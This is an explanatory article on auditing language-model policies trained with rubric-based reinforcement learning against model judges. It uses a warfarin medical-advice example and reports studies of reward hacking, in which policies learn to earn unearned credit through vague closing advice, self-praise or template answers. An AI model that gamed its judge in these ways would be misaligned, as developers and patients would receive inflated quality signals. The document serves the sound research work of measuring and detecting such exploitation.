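# Auditing policies trained by model judges when exploitation is a matter of degree

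## Training against a judge, and what it means to audit the result

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model produces responses, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards the kind of response that scored well. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an answer key or a set of software tests. Medical advice and research summaries have no such key, so developers often use a second language model to score them. The model in training is the policy, and the model whose scores serve as its reward is the judge. Judges make mistakes, and a policy that trains against one for long enough can learn to get reward from those mistakes, or from gaps in the scoring instructions, without doing better work. This unearned reward is exploitation, and an audit tries to measure how much of it a trained policy gets.

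### One training step

Many judges work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the appeal of rubrics partly to legibility: a single overall score gives no reason for itself, whereas a person can read the criteria one by one. If wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 when the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 when it does not, the reward in its simplest form is

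R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

which always lies between 0 and 1.

Policies are usually trained on such rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy samples a group of responses to each prompt; *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used 16. The judge scores every response against the prompt's rubric. To calculate each response's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep any single update small.

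The advantage depends only on differences within the group, so a judge's errors distort the update only when they favour some responses to a prompt over others. Over-crediting every response by the same amount has no effect. Basic GRPO also gives every token of a response the same advantage, so a weak passage in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the good ones.

### An answer that earns half its score

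Suppose a user writes that her father, who is 74 and takes the blood thinner warfarin, has started taking ibuprofen for his knee, and asks whether this is safe. An invented rubric for the prompt has three criteria:

- The response explains that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding (weight 5).
- The response names at least two warning signs of bleeding and advises urgent care if they appear (weight 3).
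- The response advises a call to the prescriber or pharmacist and mentions a check of the father's clotting test (weight 2).

The policy samples four responses. Response A explains the bleeding risk well, tells the daughter to watch for bleeding and get urgent help if she sees any, and ends by advising her to call the pharmacist. It doesn't name any warning signs or a clotting test. The judge marks all three criteria as met and awards 1.0. A physician who reads closely would grant only the first criterion, for a score of 0.5. Half of the reward is unearned, so the over-crediting has a severity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (none of the reward is unearned) to 1 (all of it is).

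| Response | Judge's reward | Advantage in training | Physician's score | Advantage under the physician's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +1.37 | 0.5 | +0.14 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.34 | 0.7 | +1.26 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.34 | 0.5 | +0.14 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.37 | 0.2 | −1.54 |

The update pushes hardest towards A, even though B is the best of the four responses. A and C give the same sound explanation of the bleeding risk, but A adds vague closing advice. The physician would score the two alike, so the judge's error alone makes A more probable and C less probable. Over many prompts, the policy learns to add this kind of advice.

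Judges do fail in this way. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 cases in which a judge credited a criterion that stronger models rejected. In the largest group, 32.9% of the cases, the criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit for meeting only one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable verifiers, finds that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting what they should reject, which is an error a policy can exploit.

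### What stands in for ground truth

The example assumes that the physician's verdict is correct. Real physicians disagree about such answers, and no higher authority can overrule them. Several very different replies to the daughter could all be good, and a reply can become more complete while becoming less accurate or relevant.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) measured how often physicians disagree when grading responses in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. HealthBench includes 60,896 individual judgements of whether a response met a criterion. Typically two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagree about borderline ones. This is a problem for auditing partial exploitation, because a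 half-credited answer is likely to be borderline.

Expert time is also expensive, so researchers often check the judge with a reference panel of stronger or independent raters. Mahmoud and colleagues used three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared each model's marks with medical and science experts' pass or fail labels using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two judges in the study's training runs, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, roughly three to seven points higher. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

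Price is the main reason developers do not train against a stronger judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. The researchers could afford it for a check every 20 training steps but not for every response the policy sampled.

### Proxy reward and true quality

The judge's score is a proxy for the quality the developer wants. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the score as the sum of true quality, a term for the judge's biases, and random noise. Training raises the sum, but nobody observes true quality directly, so a rising reward curve looks the same whether the answers are improving or the bias term is growing.

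In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised policies against a learned proxy reward model. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, and its score served as the true reward, so they could measure it directly. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

Studies from 2026 find the same pattern with rubric judges. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on a separate set of HealthBench prompts. The score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score on the same responses kept rising, to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges cannot explain this, because the two scores would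 then rise and fall together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge could still mislead if its own errors change along with the policy. They cite the policy's increasingly template-like answers as further evidence of exploitation.

Wang and colleagues avoided part of that difficulty by planting the bias themselves. They added a bonus to a judge's score whenever a response showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and kept the score without the bonus as a reference. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with no planted bias. After training with a bonus, it scored 44.4 when the bonus rewarded particular words, 43.2 when it rewarded phrases of blessing, and 36.1 when it rewarded self-praise. Two of the three exploited policies therefore scored higher than the starting model,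 so comparing scores before and after training would not have flagged either one.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimization" only for the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Exploitation that is a matter of degree can start well before that, while answers are still improving but part of the reward is already unearned.

A more accurate judge does not remove the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one medical policy with a much stronger judge, then asked the panel models to compare the trained policy with the original model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. In the warfarin example, no criterion penalizes a false statement about dosage, so a response could meet all three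 criteria and still mislead the daughter.

### The four parts of an audit

Financial auditors have long had to judge a large body of records from a small sample. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, defines audit sampling in *AS 2315* as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in a class to evaluate some characteristic of the class. A complete audit of a trained policy needs a population, a sampling rule, a quantity to estimate and a confidence statement.

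The population is the whole set of responses that the conclusion is about. To define it, the auditor has to specify the checkpoint (saved version of the policy) that produced the responses, the prompts it was given, and the sampling settings. A finding about responses to training prompts may not hold for the questions users will ask next month. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the trade outlet Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy describes performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy describes performance across a broader population of similar questions.

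When the expert reads a random sample of responses, each response has a known chance of selection, which justifies generalizing from the sample to the population. Reading the highest-scoring responses, or the ones a colleague found odd, may uncover an exploit faster but cannot show how common it is.

The auditor also needs to define exactly what to estimate. Two natural choices are mean severity and prevalence, the share of responses whose severity exceeds a stated threshold. Two policies can have the same mean severity but different prevalence. If every response is over-credited by 0.1, mean severity is 0.1 and prevalence above a threshold of 0.5 is zero. If one response in ten is wholly over-credited and the rest are sound, mean severity is still 0.1 but prevalence is 10%. An auditor who chooses between the measures after seeing the data can pick the more flattering one, which is why *Principles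 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines the quantity of interest as something fixed before data collection. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) warns of a related error, "target substitution", in which an easier question replaces the difficult one. An auditor would make this error by reporting how often two judges disagree when the question was how far responses are over-credited.

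The confidence statement gives a bound and a level, for example that prevalence is below 12% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure that produced the bound. Suppose a policy has produced 10,000 responses and, unknown to the auditor, 800 of them (8%) exceed the severity threshold. The auditor draws 200 at random, an expert reads them, and a standard formula converts the number of bad responses into an upper bound. A typical draw contains about 16 bad responses and gives a bound near 12%, which is correct. An unlucky draw with only nine gives a bound of about 7.7%, which is below the true rate, so the auditor's statement is false. At the 95% level, draws with nine or fewer bad responses turn up at most five times in a hundred. This does not mean that a particular bound has a 95% chance of being right, because the true rate is fixed and the bound either covers it or does not. *Prediction-Powered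 Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) also keeps the population fixed in its experiments, so that "the only randomness is which units are sampled".

The confidence level therefore covers only the chance involved in which responses were sampled. Auditors call this sampling risk, which *AU-C 530 Audit Sampling* defines as the risk that a conclusion from the sample differs from the one that the same procedure would give on the entire population. The PCAOB classes the remaining uncertainties as nonsampling risk. This includes the risk that the expert is as easily satisfied by vague closing advice as the judge, which reading more responses will not reduce.

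The statement also does not cover variation between training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues computed intervals that reflect their choice of evaluation prompts, but they could do only one run per configuration. The intervals therefore apply only to the policies they trained, and a second run of the same recipe with a different random seed might have produced different results.

### Auditing a policy and improving it

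Much of the research on exploitation aims to reduce it, which is a different task from measuring how much remains. *Rubric Dropout* tests a method that ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single criterion is a permanent target for the policy. On medical prompts late in training, ignoring about half of the criteria raised the policy's average score under the stronger judge from 28.2 to 30.1. The share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2%, so by the stronger judge's standard, a great deal of over-crediting remained.

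Testing a remedy and auditing a policy also require different evidence. To show that a remedy works, researchers compare two policies, and a reference judge that is equally too strict with both will still rank them correctly. Yang and colleagues rely on this, and for the same reason they don't interpret the absolute size of the gap between their two judges. An auditor has to report that absolute size, so any bias in the reference judge directly biases the audit's result.

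One set of expert labels cannot easily serve for both training and auditing. If a developer trains on the labels, or uses them to pick the best of several checkpoints, the resulting policy will tend to look better on the labeled prompts than on others. The policy may well have improved, but the developer needs a fresh sample to audit it.

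## Measuring exploitation that comes in degrees

An auditor who wants to report that exploitation is below some level has to choose what to count, and different choices can change the reported figure tenfold. The candidates all start from Wang and colleagues' model of a judge's score:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is error that recurs whenever a response has a certain feature, such as vague closing advice that the judge mistakes for a specific warning. Noise is error without a pattern, which may disappear when the judge scores the same response again. A policy exploits bias rather than noise, because it can learn to produce more of the features that the judge scores too highly but can't learn to cause random errors in its favor.

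True quality is unobserved, so every practical measure uses a reference score from experts or stronger judges instead. The difference between the judge's score and the reference score includes the judge's bias and noise, as well as any error in the reference.

### Severity of a single response

Let R be the judge's reward for a response, and E the score that an expert gives it under the same rubric. The severity is

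s = (R − E) / R, or 0 if E is at least as high as R

Response A in the warfarin example received 1.0 and deserved 0.5, so its severity is 0.5. A response that received 0.4 and deserved 0.2 has the same severity, although it has less unearned reward. Mean severity counts both responses equally, so it can differ from the unearned share of all reward. Suppose one response has a reward of 1.0 and a severity of 0.1, and another has a reward of 0.2 and a severity of 1. Their mean severity is 55%, but only 0.3 of the 1.2 points of reward, or 25%, is unearned.

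Setting negative values to zero prevents underscoring of one answer from cancelling overscoring of another, but it also turns noise into apparent severity. For example, an unbiased judge might score a response worth 0.5 at 0.6 half the time and at 0.4 the other half. The high scores have a severity of 0.17 and the low scores 0, so the mean severity is about 0.08 even though there is nothing to exploit. An auditor can reduce this effect by having the judge score each response several times and averaging the scores.

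### One sample of 200 responses

Suppose that an expert reviews 200 randomly drawn responses and finds the following severities:

| Severity | Responses | Contribution to total severity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |

The same sample has a prevalence of 10% if any severity counts, 4% if the threshold is 0.25, and 1% if the threshold is 0.5. Its mean severity is 4.6 divided by 200, or 2.3%.

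Small disagreements between experts can change prevalence much more than mean severity. If a second expert rated the six responses at 0.3 as 0.2, prevalence at the 0.25 threshold would drop from 4% to 1%, while mean severity would only fall from 2.3% to 2.0%. If the second expert instead found a trivial over-credit of 0.02 in each of the 180 clean responses, prevalence of any severity would jump from 10% to 100%, while mean severity would rise to 4.1%. A threshold works best where few responses lie close to it, which is hard to arrange when experts disagree mostly about borderline answers, as physicians do on HealthBench.

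The mean is steadier, but it can hide a few very bad responses. Two of the 200 responses in this sample account for 35% of its total severity. A developer worried about patients acting on a badly over-credited answer needs the prevalence at a high threshold, while one who wants to know how much of the training signal was wasted needs the mean. Reporting both is reasonable if the auditor fixes the threshold before the review. These figures describe only the sample, and an upper bound for the whole population has to be higher.

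### Replacing the expert with a stronger judge

When a stronger judge takes the expert's place, the measures compare two judges' scores. Yang and colleagues use two of them:

proxy–gold gap = average score from the training judge − average score from the stronger judge

overclaim fraction = criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects / all criteria

If the stronger judge agrees with the physician about response A, the gap for that response is 0.5. The overclaim fraction is two-thirds, because it counts every criterion equally.

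Errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap but not in the overclaim fraction. When every criterion has the same weight, the gap equals the overclaim fraction minus the underclaim fraction. The underclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge rejects and the stronger judge credits. At step 600 of the medical run without dropout, the training judge credited 87.7% of criteria and the stronger judge credited 48.7%. The gap of 39.0 points is the overclaim fraction of 41.5% minus the underclaim fraction of 2.5%. The gap and the overclaim fraction nearly agreed because the training judge was rarely too strict. A judge with 20% overclaim and 20% underclaim would have a gap of zero but still leave the policy much to exploit.

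Mahmoud and colleagues measure change between checkpoints instead. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not do so at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the policy's previous answer to the warfarin question earned credit only for explaining the bleeding risk. Response A then gains two new credits, with weights 3 and 2. If the panel rejects both, the rate for this prompt is 100%. If the previous answer had already earned the same two false credits, neither would be new, and the prompt would not affect the rate, even though half of Response A's reward would still be unearned. The exploitation rate therefore describes only the credits the policy has recently gained and cannot be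 converted into mean severity.

The measure is conservative because all three panel models must reject a criterion, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the true rate of incorrect credits. It is a lower bound only if the panel's unanimous rejections are right. They compared those rejections with experts' labels and obtained a macro-F1 of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The labels covered answers from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison does not measure how well the panel judges the trained policies' answers.

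The level of the exploitation rate is also hard to interpret, because an inconsistent judge produces new credits even when the policy does not change. For example, a frozen policy might be graded on 200 equally weighted criteria, of which its answers always meet 100 and never meet the other 100. If the judge credits the met criteria 95% of the time and the unmet ones 20% of the time, with errors independent from one checkpoint to the next, about 16 false credits (100 × 0.20 × 0.80) and 5 correct ones (100 × 0.95 × 0.05) are new at each checkpoint. The exploitation rate is then 77%, although the overclaim fraction is only 10%. Changes in the rate and comparisons between judges are more informative than its level.

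### Results with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model, in four main runs, one for each combination of two domains (medicine and science) and two judges (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B). All other training settings were the same. They calculated the exploitation rate on 300 test prompts per domain.

| Training judge | Domain | False credits before training, as a share of all criteria | Exploitation rate during training |
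|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The percentages before training use the panel's majority vote rather than unanimous rejection and come from the untrained model's answers to training prompts, so they are not starting values for the last column.

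A rising exploitation rate does not prove that the policy is exploiting the judge more. As real improvement runs out, fewer new credits are correct, so the judge's random errors make up a larger share of them. But random errors cannot fully explain the weak judge's results, because they would have left its average score flat, and that score rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. HealthBench scores, which came from another judge, GPT-4.1, also suggest more than random error. In the medical run with the weak judge, they rose from 21.4% before training to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, so the policy improved overall but lost part of its gain. In the run with the strong judge, they reached 31.6% by step 450.

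The pattern also holds for larger models. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but the share of their new credits that the panel rejected grew about as much as it did for the smaller policies.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size:

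- Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion accounted for 36.0% of cases. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement.
- Treating implicit content as explicit accounted for 34.6%. A judge might credit a warning that the daughter could infer from the answer but that the answer never states.
- Imprecise matching accounted for 29.4%. The judge accepted a related idea, or any discussion of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

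These proportions barely changed during training and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits. The policies therefore seem to have gained more often from the kinds of error the judges were already making, rather than discovering new kinds. This evidence is a little circular, because GPT-5.4 was a member of the panel and also wrote the descriptions used to sort the cases.

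The 15–28% exploitation rate under the strong judge is less certain. That judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with experts about as well as the panel models did, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. When it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the panel could therefore be wrong. Unanimous rejection makes this less likely, but only expert labels on the disputed cases could show how often it happens.

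### Planted biases and the onset of exploitation

Wang and colleagues plant a bias in their judge, so they know that part of its bias exactly. In CHERRL, their test environment, one copy of a model scores the response against the rubric, and a second copy adds 0.5 to the reward whenever it finds the chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. On each dataset they tested four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format.

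The average planted bias is 0.5 times the share of responses in which the second model finds the feature. If it finds the feature in 20% of responses, the average bias is 0.10.

Wang and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which two signals, each smoothed over five steps, both reach their thresholds. One is the average bonus, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The other is the share of high-scoring responses that show the feature, with thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Each of the 12 threshold pairs gives a candidate onset. Wang and colleagues report the most common candidate as the onset and the range from earliest to latest as an interval.

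The width of the interval depends on how gradually the behaviour appears:

| Dataset and rewarded feature | Most common onset (step) | Interval across the 12 threshold pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, rigid format | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
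| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

These ranges show how much the onset depends on its definition within a single run. They are not confidence intervals, because a second run could have a different onset under every definition. For the words rewarded on HealthBench, the definition hardly matters. For the rigid format, one definition puts the onset 142 steps later than another, so reporting a single onset step would overstate the precision.

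Looking only at high-scoring responses also overstates how common the feature is. To count as high-scoring, a response needs at least 0.99, including any bonus for the feature. A response with the feature therefore needs only 0.49 from the ordinary judge, while one without it needs 0.99. Suppose 20% of all responses have the feature, and half of those score high enough, compared with a tenth of the rest. The feature then appears in 10 of every 18 high-scoring responses, or 56%, though 20% of all responses have it.

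Within each dataset, features emerged sooner in the policies if they already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this association during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. Self-praise had the weakest association and took more than 450 steps to emerge on both datasets. This suggests an auditor should be especially alert to faults that resemble good practice, such as an extra safety warning with no specific content.

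Exploitation often spread quickly after onset. In every exploited run except the one with the rigid format, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. On HealthBench, the share of high-scoring responses with the rewarded words rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. The rigid format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When asked to produce this format, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. When Wang and colleagues varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0, a larger bonus led to earlier onset but barely changed the growth of the rigid format.

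People can grade this behaviour consistently when they know what to look for. Five of the researchers independently rated 120 responses from four runs, marking the planted feature as absent, emerging or dominant without knowing the training step or the reward. All five agreed on 85 responses, and on 34 of the other 35 their ratings differed by only one level. Auditors of a real policy don't start with a description of the shortcut, so they would probably agree less often.

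### When a fixed bias does not produce a constant error

CHERRL also helps test Yang and colleagues' argument that a fixed bias cannot make the two judges' curves move apart, because it only shifts a judge's curve by a constant. Whether the argument holds depends on what stays fixed.

One possibility is that the judge's error rates stay fixed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that even then the average error changes with the true success rate. Take a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones:

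| Answers that are correct | Answers the judge accepts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42.5% | +12.5 points |
| 60% | 65.0% | +5.0 points |
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 points |

The error varies with the true success rate and changes sign at 80%. The proxy–gold gap can therefore grow or shrink without exploitation or any change in either judge. But a judge with fixed error rates that accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones will always accept a larger share of answers when a larger share is correct. The acceptance rates of two such judges always move in the same direction, so this kind of bias cannot explain one rising while the other falls.

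The other possibility is that the judge's rule stays fixed and its error grows because the policy produces more of what the judge over-credits. In CHERRL, the bonus for a feature is always 0.5, but the average bonus grows as the policy uses the feature more often. Similarly, if a judge always over-credited vague closing advice by 0.5 and the share of answers with such advice rose from 10% to 70%, the average over-credit would rise from 0.05 to 0.35. The judge's average score could then rise from 0.65 to 0.85 while true quality fell from 0.60 to 0.50.

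The same reasoning applies to the stronger judge. Suppose it scores long answers 0.2 lower than equally good short ones. If long answers go from 10% to 70% of the total, its average score falls by 0.12 with no loss of quality. Meanwhile, the training judge's score could be rising because the answers have improved. The curves would then diverge without any exploitation. Answers do get longer in this kind of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters in the medical run with the strong judge. Yang and colleagues concede that their comparison cannot rule out this kind of divergence, which is why the template-like answers matter as separate evidence.

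*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) calls this problem version-dependent judge error. The judge doesn't change, but each new version of the model produces different outputs for it to assess. The paper cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that such errors can reverse the ranking of two models. It also cites evidence that training on human feedback can make human evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers from the trained model, so replacing the judge with people does not necessarily remove the problem.

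A small proxy–gold gap can also mislead. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies trained against judges that reason before they score. The stronger judge that was supposed to reveal exploitation also overrated these policies' outputs, which won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark scored by model judges. If both judges overrate a policy's outputs equally, the gap stays small however severe the exploitation is. To interpret the gap, an auditor needs evidence of how both judges perform on answers from the checkpoint under audit, not just on an earlier model's answers.

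### Separating learned exploitation from earlier errors

Judges make mistakes before training begins, and a policy can benefit from them without learning anything. The weak medical judge falsely credited 10.3% of all criteria when it scored the untrained model. If such errors persist through training, an audit of only the final checkpoint would count them as exploitation.

Scoring the untrained and trained models on the same prompts with the same reference shows how much the gap between the training judge and the reference grew during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies training for medical consultations, had two judges score answers against physician criteria not used in training. Before training, a judge from the training judge's model family passed the answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on about a quarter of the criteria. After training, this happened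 on nearly half. Yang and colleagues saw the proxy–gold gap on medical prompts widen from 29 to 44 points, so about 15 points of the final gap arose during training. The rest could be a difference in strictness unrelated to what the policy learned.

Subtracting the starting value gives the net change, which can understate what the policy has learned. Suppose a judge over-credits answers with confused dosage units, and mean severity is 2.3%. Training removes the confusion, but the policy starts to add vague closing advice, which the judge also over-credits, and mean severity is again 2.3%. The net change is zero, although the policy learned all of the exploitation that remains. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the kinds of error at both checkpoints as well as mean severity.

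An upper bound on total severity at the final checkpoint is safer. If the reference is accurate, learned exploitation cannot exceed total over-crediting, so the bound covers both the errors that survived from before training and those the policy found during it. The bound may be looser than necessary, but the auditor doesn't have to decide where each error came from. Someone deciding whether to use the model probably cares about the total, while a developer deciding whether to replace the judge has more reason to measure a baseline.

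Mahmoud and colleagues report changes in the exploitation rate relative to the first 25-step window of training. This removes much of the difference in starting levels between runs, but it also leaves out anything the policy learned in that window. In CHERRL, a planted feature can also be present before any exploitation. On VerInstruct, some answers used the rewarded words from the start, and only the later increase in their use indicates learning.

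### Separating judge errors from rubric gaps

The severity formula compares two applications of the same rubric. If response A also contained a false statement about dosage, which no criterion penalizes, its severity would remain 0.5. Let Q be the overall quality of a response on the same scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what the rubric covers. The total over-crediting is then

R − Q = (R − E) + (E − Q)

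The judge error is R − E, and the rubric gap is E − Q. If an expert considers the answer with the false statement worth 0.3, the judge error contributes 0.5 and the rubric gap contributes 0.2. A perfect judge would remove the judge error but not the rubric gap.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Scoring the same answers on the same criteria with a different judge isolates judge error, while keeping the judge and changing the criteria isolates gaps in the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes both comparisons. With the same judge, the trained policy scored higher than the untrained model on criteria that measured coverage and lower on the held-out physician criteria, so the difference must come from the criteria. A judge from the training judge's family measured a smaller loss on the physician criteria, so an auditor who used it would have understated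 the damage.

Without a rubric, the paper's two judges also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all of them. Because these rates differ, the result is better evidence that a rubric gap exists than of how large it is.

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel likewise preferred the original model when judging without a rubric, even though training had used the strong judge. On the panel's scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The rubrics probably explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success rate on the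 other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not rebalance the rubrics and train again. HealthBench gives it some indirect support, since its rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content, and the same kind of comparison on its prompts found a smaller loss of overall quality, 0.24 points. The judges' instructions may also have affected the result. The judges had no rubric for the individual prompt, but they were told to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This general standard favours the original model's shorter answers, and a reader who values completeness more might have chosen differently.

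Better judges seem to reduce the decline in overall quality, but they do not prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

None of these ratings can be subtracted from a rubric reward, because a point on a seven-point scale has no fixed value in units of reward. They show whether quality rose or fell but cannot supply Q in the formula. To obtain Q, an expert has to score the same response twice, first by marking the rubric criteria as written and then by rating the whole answer from 0 to 1. Experts may disagree more on the second rating, but without it auditors can assign low severity to a policy that has learned to satisfy an incomplete rubric.

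## What a random sample of expert reviews can guarantee

An expert who marks every criterion and then rates the whole answer works slowly, so an auditor may be able to get only a few hundred reviews from a population of many thousands of responses. If we assume for now that the expert never makes a mistake, the only uncertainty comes from which responses the auditor happened to draw. The auditor can put a statistical limit on that uncertainty if they draw at random from the whole population, fix the number of reviews in advance and count every response drawn.

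### When every sampled response is clean

Let p be the prevalence of responses whose severity exceeds the threshold. One random draw is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound U is the prevalence at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 100 clean reviews, U is 2.95%. Any higher prevalence would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of samples.

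| Upper bound on prevalence | Clean reviews needed | Expert time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 hours |

The bound is close to 3/n, so making it ten times tighter takes ten times as many reviews. The formula does not depend on the size of the population. In practice an auditor draws without replacement, which makes a clean sample from a faulty population slightly less likely, so the formula gives a bound slightly higher than necessary.

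Leaving out responses that are hard to grade is much more damaging. If the expert finds 10 of 200 responses too hard to grade and the other 190 are clean, all 10 could be failures, and counting them as such raises the bound from 1.5% to 8.3%. A bound based on only the 190 clean reviews would be valid only for responses that experts find easy to grade, and exploitation may well be more common among the others.

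### When the expert finds failures

The same reasoning works when x of the n responses fail. The upper bound is the prevalence at which a sample would contain x or fewer failures only 5% of the time:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson or exact binomial bound. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), which compares methods of bounding a classifier's error rate, gives an equivalent form that is easier to compute: U is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x.

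For the 200 responses with a mean severity of 2.3%, the bound depends on the threshold:

| Severity threshold | Responses above it | Prevalence in the sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10% | 14.2% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4% | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0% | 1.5% |

Each bound holds with 95% confidence on its own. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that all four hold at once can compute each at 98.75%, which raises the bound at the 0.5 threshold from 3.1% to 4.0%.

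The minimum sample size is often a poor choice, because a single failure makes the audit fail. Suppose a developer has promised to show that prevalence is below 5%, and the true prevalence is 1%. An audit of 59 responses succeeds only if all of them are clean, which happens 55% of the time. An audit of 93 responses can pass with one failure, 124 with two, and 181 with four. The largest of these audits would succeed about 96% of the time. The developer has to choose a plan before the review starts, since adding responses only after a disappointing result gives a bad policy extra chances to pass.

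### The exposed reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview

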